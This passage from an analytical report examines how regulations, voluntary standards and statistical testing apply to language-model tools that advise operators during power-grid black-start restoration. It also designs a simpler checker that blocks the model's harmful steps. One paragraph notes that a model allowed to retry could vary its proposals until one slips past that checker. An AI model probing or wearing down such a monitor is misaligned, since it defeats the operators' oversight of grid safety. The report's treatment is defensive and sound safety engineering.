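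A tool that recommends restoration steps to a critical entity is therefore more likely to be high-risk than not, although a court could disagree. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, lobbied for the opposite result, asking the European Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms" from the high-risk category. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) won't settle the matter even in final form, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

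### What the duties would demand

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Until then, the act mainly requires a utility with such a tool to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the utility does not have to guarantee any particular level.

Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though McCann FitzGerald adds that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is odd for language models because vendors replace them every few months. Replacing the underlying model without changing the screens might well count as a significant change, since it can alter every answer the tool gives, so a utility that wanted to keep the exemption would have an incentive to keep an old model.

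The amending law did not change the central duties for high-risk systems. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name) must manage risk throughout the system's life, including known risks and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a restoration tool, that would have to include the errors described earlier, such as invented breakers and stale measurements, and hurried operators accepting steps without checking them. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A simulated grid whose records are all correct would be a weak basis for such testing.

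The system must also record events automatically, and the provider and the deployer (the organisation using it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act doesn't specify what a grid log should contain. To reconstruct a wrong step, investigators would need the recommendation, the measurements and plan edition behind it, the results of the checks and the operator's response. Investigators in the Iberian inquiries struggled to establish who had known what and when, and a log like this would provide part of that information.

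The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it sets no error rate. A provider could comply with a declared accuracy far too low for 50 dependent steps if it persuaded the authorities that this was appropriate for the stated use. The system must also withstand errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings as far as possible, which after a blackout should include wrong switch positions. Compliance with the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act can be enough to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

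The act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or override an output, and stop the system. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who has two minutes for a step and no independent source of information can reject an output but has little basis for deciding whether to do so. It is unclear whether this satisfies the act. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, so there may be no outside assessment until after an accident.

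### Three tools under the same rules

| Rules | Searches the restoration plan | Recommends the next step | Issues commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC restoration standards | No mention, no obstacle | No mention; certified operator decides | No ban, but hard to reconcile with an unattended desk |
| CIP | Protection of sensitive information | Full controls likely, but open to argument | Full controls on medium- and high-impact systems |
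| EU Regulation 2017/2196 | Probably not a critical tool | Depends on how far the control room relies on it | Critical tool, with 24 hours of backup power |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Disputed, probably high-risk | Almost certainly high-risk |

The search tool is the easiest to defend because the AI Act has a further exemption for systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and finding a page fits that description well. However, the tool has to remain a search tool, and it becomes an adviser if an operator types "what should I close next?" and the model answers. Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples or marketing promote them. It would be safer for the software to return only passages from the plan and refuse anything else.

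For a tool that recommends steps, the dispute is about how the AI Act classifies it and, to a lesser extent, about the CIP test. Whatever the outcome, the restoration rules still require the utility to have an approved plan, trained operators and working communications, and the utility can't excuse a breach by saying that the software recommended the step.

The provider of a model that issues restoration commands could claim that the model is a system for operating the grid, not a safety component. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, and the Commission compares one of its examples to an emergency button. A model that runs the restoration controls the grid directly. If the provider's claim succeeded, the most dangerous of these tools would carry the fewest duties. The 2026 definition makes the claim very hard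 to sustain, because a failure of the model would plainly endanger people and property.

The AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person approve each command. A breaker closes in a fraction of a second, so for steps that nobody can undo, such as joining two islands, the person has to intervene before the model sends the command. In practice, the model would only recommend those steps.

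### Who answers for a wrong step

In North America, NERC's standards bind registered organisations, and regulators can fine them more than a million dollars a day for a serious violation. If a model's advice led a transmission operator to break a standard, the penalty would fall on the operator. It might recover some of the money from the vendor, but only if the contract allowed it. A wrong step isn't automatically a violation, because an operator can follow the approved plan and all the standards and still collapse an island.

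In the EU, the system operator likewise remains responsible for restoration. Under the AI Act, the provider is separately responsible for designing and testing the AI system, and the deployer for using it as instructed and supervising it. A utility can easily become both provider and deployer. If it takes a general-purpose model that isn't high-risk and sets it up to recommend switching steps, it changes the model's intended purpose and takes over the provider's duties.

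The original provider then has to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But under the amended act it does not have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that ignores such a clause would have to demonstrate the safety of a model without knowing anything about how it was trained. The utility should therefore get the provider's written agreement before it builds anything. National authorities would supervise the resulting system, because the amended act excludes critical infrastructure from the exclusive powers of the EU's AI Office.

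If a high-risk AI system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must report it within two days of learning of it. The collapse of an island may not count as irreversible if operators rebuild the island in an hour, even if the second attempt drains the last substation battery.

These duties don't entitle people who lose power to compensation, which depends mainly on national law and contracts. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so someone injured by a defective tool could claim against its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover a factory's lost production. The factory's owner would have to claim under the supply contract or prove that somebody was at fault, and the utility would probably argue that a certified operator had approved the step.

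## Voluntary standards and the evidence an assurance case needs

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk restoration tool to declare its accuracy but sets no minimum, and the NERC standards don't mention language models. A utility therefore has to decide what to measure and how much evidence is enough. Several voluntary documents help with what to measure but give much less guidance on the amount of evidence needed, which is partly a statistical question.

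### Advice from NERC, CISA and NIST

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, NERC takes no position on whether control rooms should use AI, because its survey and interviews found that some already do. The paper lists questions for buyers to ask about what a product can do and what would have to change in the control room. NERC warns that new technologies have often failed at first because too little thought went into how people would work with them. The PNNL participant, who needed longer to interpret the recommendations than to solve the problems himself, fits that warning. NERC also expects a support tool to free up operators' attention only if the utility doesn't add new distractions.

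NERC describes current AI, including GPT models, as unable to work outside the domain of its training. That claim is too strong for the language models of 2026, which do many tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. The caution is still sensible for black start, since few detailed records of real black starts exist to train on.

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with eight other agencies from seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can invent plausible but false answers.

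That clearly counts against a model that closes breakers unsupervised, but it's less clear whether it counts against one that recommends closing B-12, since the operator makes the decision. CISA accepts AI recommendations that support operators, but it expects language models to work mostly in business networks, on data exported from the control system. It also prefers designs that send data out to the AI system without a permanent connection back into the control system. Such a design allows a tool to display recommendations on a separate screen but not to issue commands.

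Several of CISA's other recommendations would apply directly to restoration. Utilities should test the AI first on dedicated equipment, then on a realistic copy of the system, and only then in live use. They should set thresholds for returning to conventional software and log the AI's actions under its own identity. Vendors should tell customers when they discover a product can give improper advice, and utilities should ask whether the product can run without the vendor's cloud.

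As a worked example, CISA includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits the risk that the AI misses a failure and the generator breaks down, which could do far more damage. A restoration assessment that followed this pattern might measure the hours saved but not the harmful steps.

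CISA also refers utilities to the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2023. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST defines risk by combining how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, so naming a nonexistent breaker, which wastes a minute, shouldn't count the same as joining two islands out of step. But the framework covers every industry and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so it can help a utility organise its evidence but not decide whether one harmful step in 1,000 is acceptable. CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary office and business systems.

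### SAFERai.power

The electricity industry has begun to write a framework closer to its own needs. *SAFERai.power* is an initiative of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, and restoration is one of the uses it lists. The American Public Power Association reports that the initiative has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some members therefore sell the technology that the framework will assess. EPRI says that membership fees buy no extra influence over the design.

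EPRI announced the initiative in August 2026 and plans three products:

- a risk framework, with failure modes, levels of autonomy and safeguards
- evidence packages, built around a template called the AI System Risk File
- an open-source toolkit for assessing particular uses.

In August 2026, EPRI's page listed these as future work. Its roadmap schedules version 1.0, with templates for safety and reliability cases, for months 13 to 18 and the full toolkit for 2028. If the months are counted from the announcement, version 1.0 would appear between August 2027 and January 2028. A utility that buys a tool before then can follow the outline but will have to write its own templates.

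The outline is still useful. The risk file covers a system's purpose, data sources, limitations, test results, human oversight, monitoring, incidents, and the events that trigger a new assessment. EPRI also separates the provider's evidence about a product from the utility's evidence about its own installation. A vendor's evidence that its tool works well on a simulated grid doesn't show that the tool will work well for a utility that connects it to last year's restoration plan.

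EPRI distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. The advisory level seems too broad for restoration, because it would presumably include both a tool that finds a page of the plan and one that recommends the next switching step. The framework will also consider consequences, which could distinguish the two tools, but only if assessors recognise that advice can cause serious harm when an operator has only two minutes to check it.

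### Why a language model fits IEC 61508 poorly

Engineers already have a general method, IEC 61508, for showing that electronic and programmable safety systems are safe enough. These systems carry out functions such as stopping a machine when somebody opens its guard. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

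In this method, engineers first estimate the risk of each hazard and decide how much they have to reduce it. They then specify a safety function that provides the reduction and give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function needed less than once a year, level 1 means it fails at most one time in 10 when needed, level 2 one in 100, level 3 one in 1,000 and level 4 one in 10,000. The level also determines how strictly engineers must design, test and document the function, and the rules still apply when someone modifies it later.

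The angle-checking relay at Birch suits this method because its function can be stated in one sentence. It blocks the breaker from closing if both sides are live and the phase angle between them exceeds 20 degrees.

A language model has no comparable specification. "Recommend a safe next step" states a goal but doesn't define the right answer for every combination of faults, reports and instructions. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour among the obstacles to verifying AI. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, the draft third edition requires developers to specify software safety functions. The draft also counts the software behind an operator's screen as safety-related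 if it forms part of a safety-related system.

A model's sensitivity to wording is a harder problem than its variable output, because testers can't try every way of asking a question. They can test a relay just below and just above 20 degrees, but they have no similar boundary to test in a model. If a model recommends feeder B-14 on one run and a different feeder on the next, both may be safe, and developers can also switch off the deliberate randomness.

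The supplier can also change the model. Under IEC 61508, anyone who modifies safety-related software should analyse the effects first. A utility that uses a hosted model may not know exactly what changed, and even the supplier can't predict every answer that will differ.

The draft third edition divides software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft applies to class I software and, in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It applies the integrity levels to the hardware that runs class III software but doesn't list the software as covered. A general-purpose language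 model most likely belongs in class III, so if a vendor advertises one as certified to a safety integrity level, the certification may cover only the computer it runs on.

### Letting a simpler checker carry the claim

One response is to make no safety claim for the model. The model proposes steps, a much simpler program blocks the dangerous ones, and the utility assures only that program. ISO/IEC includes this arrangement among its possible designs, as a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. The model can then change or make mistakes without undermining the safety argument, provided that the simpler program stops every harmful step.

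How far this works depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's proposals would be harmful. The checker has rules and data that should detect a share $c$ of these, and it fails on a share $f$ of the ones it should detect. The share of proposals that are harmful and still reach the operator is

$$h = p\,[(1-c) + cf]$$

Take $p$ as 2%.

| Share the checker should detect ($c$) | Failure rate on those ($f$) | Harmful steps per 1,000 proposals |
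|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 100 | 1.19 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.02 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 0.40 |

Making the checker ten times more dependable, roughly the difference between integrity levels 2 and 3, barely reduces the number of harmful steps, while extending its rules and data to cover more of the hazards cuts that number by two-thirds. A certificate for the checker's software covers software failures ($f$), but most of the remaining risk comes from incomplete coverage of the hazards ($c$). Outdated line data lower $c$ even when the software has no fault.

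The checker also has to stay simple enough to assure. It is simple to check that the two sides of a breaker aren't both live, but a dynamic simulation of an island is complex and depends on data that may be wrong. A cautious rule can sometimes replace the simulation. For example, the checker could assume that every feeder will draw twice its last reading and refuse any block above 5% of the generation online. In an island with 200 MW online, it would refuse any feeder that last carried more than 5 MW. Restoration would need more steps, but an engineer could verify the rule in an afternoon.

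Letting the model try again after each rejection weakens the protection. If the checker misses 1% of harmful proposals and the model makes ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is almost 10%. This assumes that the misses are independent, and the chance could be higher if the model varies its proposal until something passes. The software should limit the number of attempts, then hand the step back to the operator.

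Even a perfect checker can't make the model recommend a step that the grid urgently needs. So the checker can support a claim that the tool won't cause certain kinds of harm, but the utility needs other evidence that the tool helps.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tests several language models in a car steering system and builds a safety argument around two ways they can fail dangerously. The researchers intend others to repeat the argument for further failure modes. The same approach could work for a tool that recommends restoration steps, though nobody can be sure the list of failure modes is complete.

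Here is a short case for the utility that owns Alder, Birch and Cedar. The numbers are illustrative.

**Claim.** Under the operating conditions, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the steps the tool displays are harmful, meaning that carrying them out would injure somebody, damage equipment or black out an energised island. Operators who use the tool also restore power sooner than those who don't, without carrying out more harmful steps.

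**Operating conditions.**

- A certified operator decides on every step, and the tool has no connection that can send commands.
- The model, its instructions and the checker are the versions that the utility tested.
- The search index contains only the current plan and the temporary instructions in force.
- Measurements for the substations involved are less than two minutes old, or a crew has confirmed the state by telephone within the last 15 minutes.
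- The operator calls the crew before any step that nobody can undo.

**Hazards and evidence.**

| Hazard | Main protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two islands joined out of step | Checker demands a synchronising check unless one side is confirmed dead; the relay blocks a bad angle | Tests of all nine combinations of live, dead and unknown; relay test records |
| Line energised while people work on it | Checker refuses any line that the person in charge of the work hasn't cleared | Tests with missing and contradictory maintenance records |
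| Block of load too large | Limit based on twice the last reading | Dynamic simulations; measurements from past outages |
| Excessive voltage on a line | AC power flow before the step | Comparison of line data with what crews actually built |
| Advice based on an outdated grid state | Software withholds the advice | Drills in which measurements stop without warning |
| Operator accepts a harmful step | Current plan and call to the crew | Planted errors in drills |
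| Tool fails during a restoration | Separate log and practice without the tool | Drills in which the tool stops halfway |

A simple checker has the advantage that the utility can test all nine combinations in the first row. The utility can't test an operator as exhaustively, and IEC 61508 is little help there. BSI notes that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but the draft doesn't cover human factors in detail. The evidence for the last two rows therefore has to come almost entirely from drills.

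**Conditions for switching the tool off.** The operator stops using the tool and returns to the written plan if:

- the tool displays a harmful step, even if the operator refuses it
- the checker rejects three of the last ten proposals
- the measured voltage or frequency differs clearly from the prediction twice in a row
- the tool loses its measurements, or its version doesn't match the tested one
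- the operator no longer trusts it, for any reason.

Three rejections in ten proposals are worth acting on because they would rarely happen by chance. If the checker normally rejects 2% of proposals, and rejections are independent, the probability of three or more in ten is less than one in 1,000. A cluster of rejections more likely means that the tool's representation of the grid is wrong, in which case the steps that pass the checks are also suspect. The utility should choose these limits before a blackout, because an operator who is behind schedule will find it hard to give up a tool that seems to be saving time.

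### Drills that could produce the evidence

Utilities already have to hold restoration drills, so some of the necessary staff and simulators exist. But a credible test would need much more than adding the tool to an ordinary drill. The simulator must reproduce inrush currents, frequency dips and cold load pickup, which a power-flow calculation alone would miss.

The organisers should also run some drills with wrong or outdated information, to test whether the tool copes with a false picture of the grid. SCADA could show a breaker open when it is closed, or a substation could stop sending data while its last values stay on the screen. A black-start station could start, run for twenty minutes and trip, similar to what happened in Spain. A colleague playing the field crew could report a faulty breaker only when the operator tries to close it.

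To test whether operators catch bad advice, the organisers might replace two of the tool's 50 recommendations in a drill with harmful ones that resemble its real mistakes, such as an old voltage limit or a missing synchronising check. They would leave these out when counting the tool's own errors. Over 60 such drills, the 120 planted errors would be enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about seven percentage points. Some drills should contain no planted errors, because operators who expect two in every drill will look for them much harder than they would in a real blackout.

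Each team should work some scenarios with the tool and others without it, in random order. If every team worked without the tool first, as in the pathology experiment, the effect of the tool couldn't be separated from the effect of practice. Experienced operators should then judge the teams' steps from the simulator's records, without knowing when a team had the tool.

Evaluators should count the harmful steps that the tool displayed separately from those that operators carried out. They should also measure the time until nuclear stations have outside power and the time until most customers are reconnected. They should measure how long a team takes to rebuild a collapsed island and how well it carries on when the tool stops, because a team may be half an hour faster while everything works but lose two hours when the tool fails.

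Some of these comparisons need far more drills than others. Suppose restoration takes 5.3 hours without the tool and 4.4 hours with it, with a standard deviation of one hour between drills. About 20 drills in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a fall in harmful steps from 0.5% to 0.1%, each group would need about 2,900 independent steps, or 58 drills. A fall from 0.5% to 0.4% would require about 70,000 steps per group, more than any utility will ever collect. A realistic programme can therefore detect a time saving or a large change in safety in either direction, but not a small change in safety.

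### How many steps are enough

The first claim in the assurance case has a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate of harmful steps is $p$ and the steps are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a tool exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-0.001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

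To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 steps are harmful, a utility needs about 3,000 test steps without a harmful one, or 60 drills of 50 steps. The statisticians' shortcut $3/p$, where $p$ is the highest acceptable rate of harmful steps, gives the same answer. Allowing one harmful step in the test raises the requirement to about 4,740 steps, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The utility has to decide before testing how many to allow, because it loses the 95% confidence if it keeps extending a failed test until the figures look acceptable.

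A tool also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably:

| True rate of harmful steps | Chance of 3,000 steps without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

A tool with half the permitted rate would fail the test about four times in five. A failed test therefore shows that the utility lacks the evidence to claim that the tool is within the limit, but it doesn't prove that the tool exceeds it.

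The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Steps within a drill share the same operators, faults and measurements, so one wrong belief can spoil several in a row, and a correct picture of the grid can make all 50 easy. Fifty good steps in one drill are therefore weaker evidence than one good step in each of 50 drills. A common approximation divides the number of steps by

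$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of steps per drill and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.02, the utility needs 119 drills instead of 60. At 0.1 it needs 354, and if every drill is either entirely good or entirely bad, it needs 3,000. Nobody has measured the correlation for restoration tools, and a test without failures can't reveal it.

The utility can avoid this problem by making its claim about whole restorations. If 60 independent drills contain no harmful step, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of such restorations would contain one, however strongly the steps within each drill are related. A rate of 1 in 1,000 independent steps would give the same 4.9% over 50 steps, so the claim about whole restorations is about as strong, and it is easier for a manager or regulator to interpret. Whether a 5% risk is acceptable depends on how many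 harmful steps the operator would catch and how often teams without the tool make such errors.

The drills still have to differ from one another. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that traditional software failures are systematic, not random. A program with a fault fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, so an error rate has meaning only for a particular mix of situations. If no drill includes a line under maintenance, 3,000 good steps provide no evidence about that hazard. The utility should draw most scenarios at random from a wide range of faults and weather damage, and score a set of deliberately difficult cases separately.

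NERC requires a reliability coordinator to hold two drills a year, and at that rate 60 drills would take 30 years. Utilities could pool their results, but only for the parts of the tool and its installation that they share. A better option is to test the tool mostly without people. Software can run it through simulated restorations day and night, with scripted operators and crew reports. Chowdhury and Li's system needed 2.6 minutes per suggestion on the 118-bus network. At that speed, the 3,000 steps in 60 drills would take about 130 hours, and 354 drills would take about a month. The utility can then reserve its human drills for measuring how operators respond to the advice, which scripts can't do.

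### When the model changes

A new version of the model weakens most of this evidence, because the utility tested the old version. The new version may be better on average and still fail in situations the old one handled. In the LARA tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of three models on the small network but worse than Llama on the larger one. Changing the model's instructions or the search software can have similar effects.

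When the language model is replaced, evidence about the relay and the checker remains valid if neither has changed. Evidence about how often operators catch the model's errors is less reliable, because they may have learned to recognise the old model's typical mistakes or may check a more fluent model's output less carefully.

To test a new version of the tool, a utility can reuse the 3,000 situations from the first test. If 2,900 recommendations are identical, engineers need to examine only the 100 that changed. But a changed step also changes what happens next, so the utility has to rerun complete restorations as well. It should include new scenarios, because the developers may have used the old ones to improve the tool.

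Testing many versions also increases the chance that one passes by luck. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if ten such versions come up for approval over several years, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Fewer updates would reduce this risk and the cost of testing. A utility that runs the model on its own computers can keep the tested version in service until a replacement has passed. A utility that uses a hosted model needs a contract that guarantees access to the old version for at least as long as the tests take.
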